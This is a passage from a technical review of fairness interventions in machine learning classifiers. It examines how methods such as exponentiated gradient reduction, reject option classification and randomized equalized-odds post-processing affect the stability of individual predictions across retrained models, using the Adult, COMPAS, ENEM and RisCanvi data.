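Suppose two students each have ten base scores with a spread of 0.05, averaging 0.80 for the first student and 0.52 for the second. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 gives the first student ten 1s, so the spread drops to zero. The second student's scores probably fall above 0.5 for six or seven seeds and below it for the rest, so rounding raises the spread to about 0.5. Rounding doesn't change any of the ten decisions for either student. When ten models output only 0 or 1, the spread is 0.32 even if just one output differs from the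 other nine.

Rounding alone therefore lowers the spread for clear cases and raises it steeply for close ones, as the interventions did on ENEM.

Long and colleagues noticed the problem and partly addressed it by rounding the base models' scores before comparing their spread with that of the fair models' scores. They added this comparison to the paper's opening figure after the first version (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023, *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*).

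Rounding explained nearly all of the spread for one weak setting of reject option classification, which left the gap at 0.26, about where it started. The spread under that setting largely matched that of the rounded base models. But in the opening example, rounding did not explain all of the spread. After the team excluded students whose spread was very low in both sets of models, the largest remaining group had a spread of zero under the rounded base models and a median spread of about 0.15 under the fair models. All ten base models had given these students the same decision, so the variation in their scores must have come from the intervention.

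It is harder to say how large this effect is. The group is the largest among students with unstable scores, but that does not tell us what share of all students it makes up, or how many students moved the other way and became more stable. A spread of 0.15 also need not mean conflicting decisions. If nine models give a student a score of 1 and the tenth gives 0.53, the spread is 0.15 and all ten scores are above the threshold. (Exponentiated gradient reduction is a special case. Because of its random draw, a score of 0.53 means a 53% chance of acceptance, so the tenth model's decision really is close to a coin flip.)

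The 20% figure needs the same caution because some of those students may have been close calls before the intervention, like the student with an average score of 0.52, whose decision already depended on the seed. Much of the increase may also have come from the form of the output. Strict and loose fairness limits both push scores towards 0 and 1, which would help explain why changing the limit had little effect. Self-consistency would be a better test than score spread because it doesn't change when the scores are rounded.

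### Which people does an intervention change?

Krco and colleagues started with a single base model, a neural network, and examined whose predictions each fairness intervention changed. They used Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and two sets of bank records. They tested five methods that aim for statistical parity: learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient reduction, adversarial debiasing, reject option classification and separate thresholds for each group. They also tested versions of three of these methods that aim for equalized odds.

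They measured how far the affected people overlapped:

overlap = (people whom every method changes) / (people whom at least one method changes)

The overlap was below 9% on all five data sets, and below 2% for the statistical parity methods on the Credit loan default data. Krco and colleagues conclude that the choice of method largely determines who is affected, even when the methods reach similar scores.

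The measure makes the methods look more different than they are, because it shrinks with every method added. Suppose several methods each change a random 80% of the same pool of people. The expected overlap is 67% for two methods but 33% for five, even though any two of the five still overlap by 67% on average.

The overlap is also low whenever some methods change many more predictions than others. On the Credit data, reject option classification changed 0.42% of predictions on average and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.41%. Even if the second method had changed every prediction that the first changed, the overlap could not have exceeded about 2%.

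The methods also did not all end up at the same point on the fairness-accuracy curve. On Adult, exponentiated gradient reduction had an accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 81.7% to 83.2% for learned fair representations, adversarial debiasing and reject option classification. Some of its disagreement with the other methods therefore comes from its additional errors.

#### Rerunning one method

A second experiment comes closer to the question of stability. The team ran each method ten times on the same base model and counted the people whose prediction changed in every run. With the base model fixed, someone whose prediction changes in k of the ten runs gets conflicting decisions from k × (10 − k) of the 45 possible pairs of runs. From the two published figures for each method, one can work out the lowest and highest disagreement that two runs could have had on average. These are the results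 on Adult for the methods that aim at statistical parity:

| Method | Changed in an average run | Changed in all ten runs | Possible disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.89% | 0.06% | 4% to 34% |
| Learned fair representations | 11.66% | 2.40% | 2% to 19% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% | 2% to 15% |
| Separate group thresholds | 8.57% | 8.49% | under 0.2% |
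| Reject option classification | 11.17% | 11.17% | 0% |

The contrast between 18.89% and 0.06% exaggerates the instability in the same way that ambiguity does, because a person whose prediction changes in nine of ten runs does not count as changed in every run. The lower end of each range assumes that the prediction for everyone outside the "all ten" column changes in either nine runs or none. The upper end assumes that the changes are spread as evenly as possible across people. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

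For exponentiated gradient reduction, some of this variation may come from the random draw at each prediction rather than from retraining. On COMPAS, the statistical parity version was very stable. It changed 31.12% of predictions on average, and 29.70% changed in all ten runs. The equalized odds version changed about as many on average, 29.92%, but only 0.07% changed in all ten runs. This difference could arise if the statistical parity version put nearly all its weight on a single model, so that the draw hardly mattered.

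The separate group thresholds show a similar difference. They were almost perfectly stable when the aim was statistical parity. When the aim was equalized odds, they changed 4.61% of the predictions on Adult in an average run, but only 1.56% of the predictions changed in every run. The base model was the same throughout, so the method must have introduced the variation. The source was probably the random step that Narla found in Fairlearn, since Krco and colleagues used Fairlearn's implementation.

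Reject option classification looks perfectly stable because it is deterministic and the base model never changed. In practice, a lender would also retrain the base model, which would move some applicants into or out of the band around the threshold where the method applies. When Long and colleagues varied the base model, the same method gave very unstable scores to the less stable half of students, although rounding accounts for some of that instability.

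#### Five questions about a fair model

Krco and colleagues turned their comparisons into a checklist called FRAME, short for Fairness Arbitrariness and Multiplicity Evaluation. It asks five questions about a model that replaces a biased one:

- How many people get a different decision?
- How many of the changes are favourable, and how many unfavourable?
- What happens to the acceptance rate?
- Who are the people affected?
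- Do some subgroups still face a large gap?

To answer them, an auditor needs only the predictions of both models for the same people and some facts about those people.

The results differed widely between methods. On four of the five data sets, the two post-processing methods changed the fewest predictions, as one might expect, since they adjust an existing model instead of training a new one. On Adult, more than 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient reduction went against its purpose by taking the favourable prediction, a high income, away from women or giving it to men. For learned fair representations, the share was 15%. Such changes do not help close the gap in acceptance rates, and the authors think that some are side effects of keeping the new model accurate.

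Two methods can nearly equalize acceptance rates in quite different ways. On Adult, the base model gave the favourable prediction to 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. Reject option classification left the women's rate unchanged and cut the men's to 9.3%, while learned fair representations brought both rates to between 17% and 18%. The two methods were about equally accurate, at 82.3% and 81.7%. But learned fair representations accepted about twice as many people, so the two methods must have given different predictions to at least 8% of the population.

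Women whose predictions changed only under learned fair representations differed in marital status and education from those whose predictions changed only under adversarial debiasing. When the team retrained the methods, other features separated the two groups of women, so the first result does not show a consistent tendency of either method. Most methods, however, mainly changed predictions for people whom the base model had scored near the threshold.

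Among people under about 26, most of the methods that aimed at statistical parity accepted one sex at less than half the rate of the other, even though the two sexes' overall acceptance rates were nearly equal.

We can't tell from these results whether the interventions made predictions less stable. Each data set had only one base model, so there is no level of disagreement from before the intervention to compare with. A neural network trained ten times with different seeds would also have given some people conflicting predictions without any intervention.

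### Fair models that mostly agree

Singh and Castillo report much more agreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They used prison records to build a data set of 17,542 releases and tested their own models on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

These models are simple scoring systems that assign whole-number points to features of a prisoner's history and situation, and predict reoffending if the total reaches a threshold. The researchers first searched for an accurate scoring system. They then looked for others whose error was within one percentage point of that system's and that had the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten searches from different starting points produced 78 models. In the fairest of them, every difference in error rates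 was about five percentage points or less on the test data.

All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people released. Two models agreed on 91% of people on average, so the 9% they disagreed on all came from the remaining 30% or so. For one of those people, two randomly chosen models disagree about 30% of the time on average, as they would if the models split 64 to 14. Most of the contested cases were close to the threshold. The points that the models gave to the same feature varied a good deal, so the models were not near-copies of each other.

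This prediction task was not easy either. Before the search for fairer models, the scoring systems made correct predictions for roughly 65% of people in the test data, close to the accuracy on ENEM. Models with that much error can disagree often, but these made many of the same mistakes.

Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements they placed on their models may have contributed to the agreement. Besides keeping differences between groups small, each model had to lower a prisoner's score, or at least not raise it, when the prisoner made progress in rehabilitation. Models in earlier studies of disagreement often had to meet only an accuracy standard. The original intuition that more constraints leave less room for disagreement may be right here, but the main results include no comparable set of models without the fairness requirement. They also do not separate the effect of that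 requirement from the effects of the rehabilitation rule and the models' simplicity.

The second stable result comes from *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which tested six post-processing methods on student records from a public college in Ontario, using a model like those colleges buy to identify students at risk of not finishing. One of the methods trains a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and then replaces some of the original predictions. The team reran this method with 20 different seeds for the surrogate.

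The method altered almost the same number of predictions in every run. When the groups were domestic and international students, it altered 706 of 42,138 predictions each time. When the groups were based on gender, it altered none, and when they were based on age, it altered 86 in 19 runs and 87 in the other.

This checked whether the published results depended on a lucky seed. It is a much narrower test than retraining the whole system, because the base model stayed the same throughout and the surrogate was a logistic regression, whose training normally reaches nearly the same solution whatever the seed. The team also reports how many predictions changed, but not whether the same students were affected each time. They probably were, since each group's error rates were also identical across runs.

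The example also shows that stability by itself has little value. All 706 changes favoured international students, because the team's version of the method treats the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. But the base model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and only 75.6% of domestic students. The intervention raised the international figure to 95.6% and left the domestic figure unchanged. Among international students who would in fact struggle, the share wrongly marked as on track rose from 56% to 77%, and the method made this same mistake all 20 times.

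### Why the results differ

*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on the reproducibility of fairness audits, distinguishes variation in the fitted model from variation in the analyst's choices and in the records. The experiments here kept the records fixed but varied different parts of the process:

| Experiment | What varied | Disagreement without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | The seed of the base model | Measured with the same ten seeds |
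| Krco and colleagues, overlap | The choice of intervention | No comparison, only one base model |
| Krco and colleagues, ten runs | Randomness within the intervention | No comparison, only one base model |
| Singh and Castillo | The starting point and course of the search | Not in the main results |
| McConvey and colleagues | The seed of the surrogate | No comparison, only one base model |

Only the first of these experiments can show that an intervention increased disagreement. The second shows that a developer's choice of method affects who gets which decision, and that would be true even if every method were perfectly stable. The third and fifth measure the randomness that a method adds to a fixed set of scores, but leave out any instability in the base model that the method passes on or amplifies.

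The headline figures are also closer than they seem, because one describes the worst-off people and the other is an average over everyone. In the opening example of Long and colleagues, about half of the students had consistent predictions and 20% had predictions near a coin flip. If self-consistency was 1 for the first group, 0.5 for the second and somewhere in between for everyone else, the average was between 0.75 and 0.90. The RisCanvi models averaged 0.91. With 70% unanimity, that average would still allow the models to split evenly on about 17% of people.

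There is a simple limit on how much an intervention can do in either direction. Suppose each fair model differs from its own base model on at most a share c of people. Two fair models can then disagree only where their base models disagreed or where at least one of them changed a prediction, so

disagreement after ≤ disagreement before + 2c

By the same reasoning, the intervention can't reduce disagreement by more than 2c. The surrogate method in Ontario changed 1.7% of predictions in the comparison of domestic and international students, so it could have added at most 3.4 percentage points of disagreement, however random it was. Exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.89% of predictions on Adult, so it could have added up to about 38 points. An auditor can compute this limit from one base model and one fair model per seed, and a low limit rules out a large effect on disagreement between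 any two seeds.

A method that changes many predictions does not necessarily make them less stable. Reject option classification changed 11% of predictions on the Adult dataset, but with the base model fixed, it changed the same 11% every time.

The evidence that equalizing groups makes individual predictions less stable is strongest for exponentiated gradient reduction. It raised the spread of scores when Long and colleagues varied the seed of the base model, and it often changed different people's predictions from run to run when Krco and colleagues held the base model fixed. Part of that instability is by design. Results for Leveraging and the RisCanvi models suggest that predictions can be fairly stable when the gap between groups is small. For the other methods, we lack figures for the self-consistency of decisions before and after the intervention, for the same people and seeds.

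## Why can a fairness constraint add instability?

Most of the interventions that Long and colleagues tested made many people's scores less stable, even though a fairness constraint rules out models. Having fewer models should reduce ambiguity if the limit on error stays the same. Otherwise, the remaining models can disagree more than the original set did.

### Fewer models, more disagreement

Suppose the lender will use any model with an error of at most 21%, and then adds a requirement that the gap between groups be at most 0.05. The models that meet both requirements are a subset of the original set, so if two of them conflict about an applicant, the original set already contained that conflict. Adding the fairness requirement can therefore reduce ambiguity or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it.

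Average agreement has no such guarantee. Suppose 90 of 100 acceptable models accept an applicant and 10 refuse. Two models drawn at random agree 82% of the time. If the fairness requirement eliminates 80 of the models that accept, the remaining 20 split evenly, and two drawn at random agree only 47% of the time.

Even ambiguity can rise if the fairness constraint changes the limit on error. This can happen when the limit is set relative to one model, such as the most accurate one or, in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, a reference model that performs well enough. Suppose the best unconstrained model has an error of 20% and the best fair model has 23%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 21% without the constraint and 24% with it. None of the fair models were in the original set, so they can disagree with one another more than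 the original models did.

An experiment with ten seeds also samples only the models that training tends to produce. Thousands of models may be acceptable while ordinary training returns only a few nearly identical ones. A fairness intervention replaces that training procedure or adds a step to it. The fairness requirement may leave only a few hundred acceptable models, but if the new procedure can return any of them, ten runs will show more disagreement than before.

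### Two best thresholds instead of one

Long and colleagues show how a constraint can create a tie, using a model that applies a single threshold to one score. Without a constraint, a threshold of 0 is more accurate than any other, and its equalized odds gap is 0.15. If the gap must be at most 0.1, two thresholds tie for the lowest error, one on each side of 0.

Bell curves can reproduce these numbers. Suppose two groups are the same size and half the people in each are qualified. In group A, qualified people score 1 on average and unqualified people score −1. In group B the averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so the score separates qualified from unqualified people less well. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each of these averages. The gap is largest at a threshold of 0 and shrinks in both directions, because a very low threshold accepts nearly everyone in both groups and a very high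 one rejects nearly everyone.

| Threshold | Error | Equalized odds gap | Share of people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.27 | 36% | 0.10 | 83% |
| 0 | 23% | 0.15 | 50% |
| 1.27 | 36% | 0.10 | 17% |

Every threshold between −1.27 and 1.27 exceeds the limit on the gap, and every threshold outside that range makes more errors. The two tied thresholds, −1.27 and 1.27, give opposite decisions to the two-thirds of the population who score between them.

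If only the most accurate model counts as acceptable, the constraint raises ambiguity from zero to 67%. If any threshold with up to 36% error counts, ambiguity is 67% with or without the constraint, because the unconstrained set already contains both ends of the range. But two thresholds drawn at random from the whole range disagree, on average, on slightly less than a quarter of people. The constraint removes the middle of the range and leaves only the ends.

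Accuracy falls far more in this example than on ENEM, the Brazilian exam data, where the interventions lowered it by one point. With a looser limit on the gap that lowered accuracy by only one point here, the tied thresholds would be at about −0.3 and 0.3, and they would classify about 18% of people differently.

The tie arises because the constraint is non-convex. A constraint is convex if every blend of two models that satisfy it also satisfies it. Here both tied thresholds satisfy the constraint, but their midpoint, 0, does not. The error is like a round bowl with one lowest point. A convex constraint slices off part of the bowl, and what remains still has one lowest point. A non-convex constraint can cut a hole in the bottom, and the lowest remaining points are then on the rim, possibly on opposite sides.

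Some methods avoid this by using a convex substitute for the gap. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, explain that the real gap in acceptance rates is non-convex because it changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary. The substitutes limit the correlation between a person's group and the prediction. If the training loss is a bowl like the one just described, the constrained model is unique, but it may not be very fair. On one set of university admissions data, a method of this kind raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6% but could not raise it further.

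An exact tie would be rare in practice, but a near-tie has much the same effect. With 1,000 training records, the measured difference in error between the thresholds at −1.27 and 1.27 varies by about 2.6 percentage points by chance, so the other threshold could easily have the lower error in a new sample. This can happen with any intervention that seeks the most accurate model within a limit on the gap. Retrained models then disagree mainly when the records change, since an exact search returns the same model for the same data. A method that starts from random weights could also reach either solution from the same data. An auditor who suspects this problem should look for retrained models that fall into separate clusters, with similar accuracy and gaps but different acceptance rates.

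### Different people can close the same gap

The lender's base model accepts 56 of 100 people in group A and 32 of 100 in group B. If the lender closes the gap by accepting 24 more people from B, half of whom would repay, accuracy stays at 80%. Accuracy also stays at 80% if the lender instead accepts 12 fewer people from A and 12 more from B, where half of each 12 would repay. Both models satisfy statistical parity exactly, but the first accepts 112 people and the second accepts 88.

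Even if the lender decides to accept 44 people in each group, it still has to choose which ones. In group A alone, there are more than 340 million ways to refuse 6 of the 48 accepted repayers and 6 of the 8 accepted defaulters.

Good scores narrow this choice a great deal. Lipton and colleagues show that the most accurate way to reach a given gap in acceptance rates is to use one threshold per group, accepting the refused people most likely to repay in one group and refusing the accepted people least likely to repay in the other. For statistical parity, they show that the best solution is unique as long as no sizeable share of people have exactly the same probability of repaying. The instability therefore comes from methods that do not follow the order of repayment probabilities within each group, or from scores too noisy to establish that order.

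Methods that train a new model, such as learned fair representations, adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient reduction, have the most freedom over whose decisions change. This freedom causes models retrained with the same method to disagree about individuals. An auditor can detect this by rerunning the intervention on a fixed base model. If the groups' acceptance rates vary between runs, the method is closing the gap in different directions, for example by raising one group's rate in one run and lowering the other's in another. If only the accepted people change, the method is reaching the same rates with different people.

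### Some fair models decide partly at random

Equalized odds is harder to reach than statistical parity because two error rates must match across groups at once. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. With one threshold per group, both rates match only where the groups' curves meet. In the bell-curve example, the curves meet only at the useless ends, where the model accepts everyone or no one.

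Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random, which lets a group reach any point below its curve. Their simplest version starts from a model's yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.9 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and the false positive rates are 0.27 and 0.24. Rejecting each accepted person in group A with probability 1/9 multiplies both of that group's rates by 8/9:

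0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 and 0.27 × 8/9 = 0.24

The equalized odds gap is now zero, but everyone in group A whom the model accepted has a one-in-nine chance of a random refusal. A person whose chance of acceptance is p gets conflicting decisions from two draws with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 20% here. After ten draws, 69% of these people would have received conflicting decisions, even though the model never changed.

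Equalized-odds post-processing and exponentiated gradient reduction both use random draws to make decisions, which makes individual predictions unstable even within one deployed model. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, object that the same person may get different treatment each time the model classifies them. Running the same people through the same fitted model twice tests for this, since any difference must come from the random draw. Hardt and colleagues show that random decisions are unnecessary if only the true positive rates have to match, or if the groups' ROC curves coincide.

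Designers accept the randomness because it reduces the loss of accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only non-random classifiers with statistical parity accept everyone or refuse everyone, and each is wrong half the time. A randomised classifier with statistical parity is wrong three-eighths of the time. In the bell-curve example, a classifier can apply the threshold of 0 to two-thirds of applicants, chosen at random, and accept all the others. This gives a gap of 0.10 with 32% error, compared with 36% for either of the tied thresholds.

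Randomising also avoids the non-convexity, because random thresholds make the set of achievable error rates convex (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025, *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*). The model no longer has to be on one side of the hole, but some of its decisions now depend on a random draw. Jiang and Dobriban limit this by choosing the random mixture that changes the fewest decisions on average.

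#### Unequal odds

Random decisions can also give people in different groups different chances. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) examine this in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, using US credit scores and the version of Hardt and colleagues' method with two thresholds per group. Everyone in a group who scores between its two thresholds gets the same chance of a loan. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance, although those at 25 are 6.6 times as likely to default. At 24.5 the chance drops to zero, although the risk of default is only 3% higher than at 25.

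Black applicants between their group's thresholds have a 97.2% chance of acceptance, while white applicants between theirs have a 50% chance. Neither chance is available in the other group. Two random draws would give conflicting decisions for half of these white applicants but only about 5% of these Black applicants. Equalized odds still holds because it restricts only the groups' average error rates. Small and colleagues propose a further criterion, equalized individual odds, which requires any chance of acceptance available in one group to be available in the others.

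Small and colleagues replace the flat chance with a curve that rises smoothly with the score. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the curve, while accuracy and the equalized odds gap hardly change. Such a curve should also make decisions somewhat more stable, because moving individual chances towards 0 or 1 reduces the average of 2p(1 − p) if the average chance stays the same.

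#### Removing the random draw

Wu and colleagues compare ways to turn a randomised classifier into an ordinary one. One method, which Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan proposed in 2019, uses a hash function to turn a person's data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. That number is the person's threshold, and the model accepts them if their chance of acceptance reaches it. Applying again with the same data no longer helps, and the averages stay close to those of the randomised model. But two nearly identical people, each with a chance of about 50%, get different decisions about half the time. Wu and colleagues prove that this can be almost as bad for similar people as deciding each person's case by an independent coin toss.

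Drawing one random threshold for everybody avoids that problem. People with chances of 0.50 and 0.52 get different decisions only if the threshold falls between the two numbers, which happens 2% of the time. But the number of people accepted can vary widely. If everyone has a chance of 0.5, the model accepts either everyone or no one. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that usually gives similar people the same threshold.

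All three methods keep a deployed model's decisions consistent, but they don't ensure consistency between retrained versions. If the lender draws a new hash function or threshold whenever it retrains, a person with probability p of approval still gets conflicting decisions from two versions with probability 2p(1 − p).

For methods that balance error against penalties during training, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) instead keeps the final penalties and trains one ordinary model with them, which may reduce accuracy somewhat or slightly breach the fairness limit. A randomised model may have no good ordinary substitute if many people share a score. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) cites a proof by Cotter and colleagues that the size of such clumps limits how closely an ordinary classifier can imitate a randomised one. For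 example, if a fifth of applicants have the same score and the randomised model accepts half of them, an ordinary rule that uses only the score must accept all of them or none.

### Small differences near a threshold

Fairness interventions tend to change decisions for people close to the threshold, where a slightly different base score is enough to change the outcome. For example, if reject option classification uses a band from 0.45 to 0.55 and group B is the disadvantaged group, it in effect sets a threshold of 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B.

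Suppose an applicant from group A scores 0.54 with one seed and 0.56 with another. Both base models accept this applicant, but their decisions conflict after the intervention. If another applicant from A scores 0.49 and 0.51, the base models conflict, but both models refuse the applicant after the intervention. The intervention has moved the unstable region along the score scale, and total disagreement rises only if more people score near the new thresholds or their scores vary more there.

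A rough formula makes this easier to judge. If σ is the score spread across seeds and g is the share of people per unit of score near the threshold, then for roughly normal variation

disagreement between two models ≈ 1.13 × g × σ

With a spread of 0.05 and 2% of people in each hundredth of the scale, two models disagree about 11% of people. If the new thresholds are in a denser region, with 3% in each hundredth, they disagree about 17%. The base scores in the ENEM experiment followed a bell curve. If its peak was near 0.5, moving the thresholds away from the peak should have reduced disagreement, so this effect would not explain an increase.

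A fairness constraint could add instability if tuning produces different thresholds from run to run. If the threshold and the scores each vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, expected disagreement is about 41% higher than with a fixed threshold.

This explanation applies to methods that adjust thresholds. The added instability appears only when the base model changes, so Krco and colleagues saw none in reject option classification. An auditor can separate the instability caused by the base model from that caused by threshold tuning by running two rounds of retraining, the first with the thresholds fixed and the second with the thresholds retuned each time.

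### Irrelevant features as stand-ins for the group

Many methods use each person's group during training but withhold it from the finished model, usually because the law restricts decisions based on it. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. To close the gap between groups, the model has to infer each person's likely group from other features.

They illustrate the result with invented hiring records for 2,000 people. Past employers hired on work experience alone, and women averaged 5 years of it while men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A standard method of this kind nearly equalized the hiring rates of men and women by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost the job because their hair was short, while some men with too little experience got one because their hair was long.

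Few employers would record hair length, but ordinary features can play the same role. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a model could favour applicants in human-computer interaction, an academic sub-field that more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning.

Lipton and colleagues found the pattern in real applications to a US master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the team created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a model with and without the fairness method. The method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of 5 women whose other features resembled the men's. It made these changes even though the features predicted gender only slightly better than chance.

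Retraining the hair-length model on the same data would probably produce the same decisions every time. Its decisions are arbitrary because they depend on an irrelevant feature, not because they depend on the seed. Instability arises when several features can stand in for gender. If hair length and height reveal gender about equally well, one run may rely mostly on hair length and another mostly on height. Short-haired women would then lose out in the first run and tall women in the second. Adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient reduction can have this problem when group membership is not among the model's inputs.

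Separate group thresholds avoid the problem because they keep the order of scores within each group. An auditor can therefore test for the problem by checking whether the fair model refuses some people while accepting others from the same group with lower base scores, and whether the features that explain these reversals change from run to run. The test needs some care because random decisions also break the order.

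### When a constraint should reduce disagreement

A constraint should help when it breaks a tie between models without costing accuracy. In the earlier example from Marx and colleagues, each of four linear classifiers is wrong about one of four combinations of features, with 25 people in each. Now divide the 100 people into two groups:

| | Combination 1 | Combination 2 | Combination 3 | Combination 4 |
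|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (40 people) | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Group B (60 people) | 15 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The classifier that is wrong about combination 1 misclassifies 25% of each group. The other three have accuracy gaps between groups of at least 20 percentage points. Limiting that gap to 10 points leaves only one classifier, so ambiguity drops from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy.

The search by Singh and Castillo also had conditions that favour agreement. The error limit stayed at one percentage point above the error of an accurate scoring system even when fairness was required, so each search could only narrow the set it started from. The scoring systems make no random decisions. Singh and Castillo's rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a prisoner's score is a convex constraint, because it only forbids negative points for certain features, and any blend of two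 systems that satisfy it also satisfies it.

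## How far can a curve from one training run be trusted?

Retraining a model usually changes who gets accepted and moves the model's point on the curve. The point does not move only if the changes cancel out within each group, as they did for the lender's two models, which had the same eight counts.

The importance of variation between training runs depends on what the curve is for. A lender about to deploy a particular model needs to know that model's gap, which it can measure more precisely by testing the model on more people. But a researcher comparing two interventions needs to know what each usually produces, and a single run shows only one of the possible results.

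### Why small groups give noisy gaps

In the lender's test, 48 of the 60 repayers in group A and 26 of the 40 in group B were accepted, a difference in true positive rates of 0.15. Suppose 16 of the repayers in A and 10 of those in B are borderline, so that each new seed accepts each of them with probability one half. Everyone else gets the same decision every time. The number of accepted repayers then has a standard deviation of √(16 × ¼) = 2 people in A and √(10 × ¼) ≈ 1.6 people in B. As rates, these are 2/60 = 0.033 and 1.6/40 = 0.040, so

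standard deviation of the difference = √(0.033² + 0.040²) ≈ 0.05

About 95% of runs would give a difference between 0.05 and 0.25. The smaller group contributes more of this spread, even though fewer of its members are borderline, because each member has a larger effect on the group's rate. With ten times as many borrowers, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.016.

That last step assumes that retraining changes borderline people's decisions independently. Their decisions may instead change together, for example if one model gives slightly less weight to a feature that many of them share. If all ten borderline repayers in B always get the same decision, B's true positive rate will be either 21/40 or 31/40, depending on the training run, and testing more borrowers would not make that difference smaller.

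Noise also distorts the fair end of the curve, because papers plot the size of the gap and not its direction. If the two groups had equal true positive rates on average, but the difference between them had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, the gap would be about 0.04 in a typical run and about 0.006 in the best of ten. Since a curve keeps only the points that no other point beats, a researcher who plots the best of several runs is partly selecting runs that did well by chance.

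The lender's own curve may have this problem. The strong setting had a gap only 0.01 smaller than the medium one and made only three fewer errors among 200 borrowers. Training with another seed could easily reverse both differences.

All of this concerns retraining, with the same 200 borrowers in every test. Testing on a different 200 would add sampling error, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 for the difference in true positive rates. Even if the lender knew exactly which model it would deploy, it could still be unsure whether that model treats repayers in the two groups differently.

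### Small average gaps and unstable decisions

Cooper and colleagues measured how unstable both the decisions about individuals and the gaps between groups were. For each task, they split the data into training and test sets ten times, or five times for the largest data sets, and used their bootstrap procedure to train 101 models for each split. The tasks came from COMPAS, the Adult census data, German and Taiwanese credit records, newer census data from California, and mortgage applications in New York and Texas. The researchers fixed other sources of randomness as far as possible, so the models for a given split differed because of their training data.

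With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency (the chance that two of the models agree about a person) below 0.7. At 0.7, the models split about 82 to 18. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, where the models split evenly. Yet the average gaps between white and non-white defendants in the published tables were small, at 1.0 percentage point for overall error, 2.0 for false positives and 0.9 for false negatives.

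The stability of individual predictions varied widely with the type of model. With logistic regression, 23% of COMPAS defendants had a self-consistency below 0.75, compared with 54% for random forests and 63% for single decision trees. Error rates ranged only from 33% to 39%, and logistic regression had the lowest.

On Adult, a well-known data set, predictions were less stable for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues measured such differences with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is zero when two groups have the same distribution of self-consistency and grows as the distributions move apart. For random forests, it was 0.127 between men and women on Adult, but only 0.007 between white and non-white defendants on COMPAS. On Adult, 28% of men and 11% of women had self-consistency below 0.75. The models predicted a high income for only about one woman in ten, so they probably agreed on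 a low income for most women. With logistic regression, only 4% of men and 2% of women were below 0.75.

These figures come from models trained on bootstrap samples. Each sample contains only about 63% of the original records, so the models learn from noticeably different data. Retraining on the full data with a new seed might change fewer decisions.

### Are the usual benchmarks already close to fair?

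Cooper and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same experiments, arguing that most benchmarks are close to fair even without a fairness intervention, once one accounts for arbitrariness. They name two exceptions, Adult and one California task, which is predicting employment for men and women. If they are right, many papers have demonstrated their methods by removing gaps that came from using too few models.

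The argument is partly sound, because single models trained for the same task had large gaps in error rates between groups, in opposite directions. One random forest for COMPAS misclassified 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants, while another misclassified 35.2% and 42.2%, respectively. Their overall error rates were nearly identical, at 37.4% and 37.6%. A researcher who trained only the first would report unfairness towards non-white defendants, and one who trained only the second would report unfairness towards white defendants.

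Not all of that difference came from training. The three forests with the largest error gaps against white defendants all came from the same split of the data, and two of the three with the largest gaps against non-white defendants came from another, so which defendants were in the test set probably mattered too. The team also trained 100,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS and found gaps in both directions, but with a lean towards more false positives for non-white defendants that averaging would not remove.

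#### The error rates behind the claim

The published false positive and false negative figures for COMPAS understate the gaps between groups under equalized odds. For non-white defendants, logistic regression has 14.7% false positives, 18.3% false negatives and an overall error of 33.0%, which is the sum of the two. With the usual error rates, the overall error would lie between the two figures, because it is a weighted average of them. The tables must therefore give each kind of error as a share of everyone in the group, although the paper defines the rates in the usual way.

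The usual false positive and false negative rates can be calculated from the tables. The models predicted that 45.3% of non-white defendants would reoffend. False positives made up 14.7% of the group, which leaves 30.6% as true positives. Another 18.3% were false negatives, so 48.9% did reoffend and 51.1% did not. The false positive rate is then 14.7/51.1, or 29%, and the false negative rate is 18.3/48.9, or 37%. The same steps give 21% and 53% for white defendants. The gaps between the groups are about 8 and 16 percentage points, compared with 2.1 and 2.4 in the tables.

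For random forests, averaged over single models and with nobody left out, the gaps between groups in percentage points are:

| Task and groups | Positive predictions | False positives, as published | False negatives, as published | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
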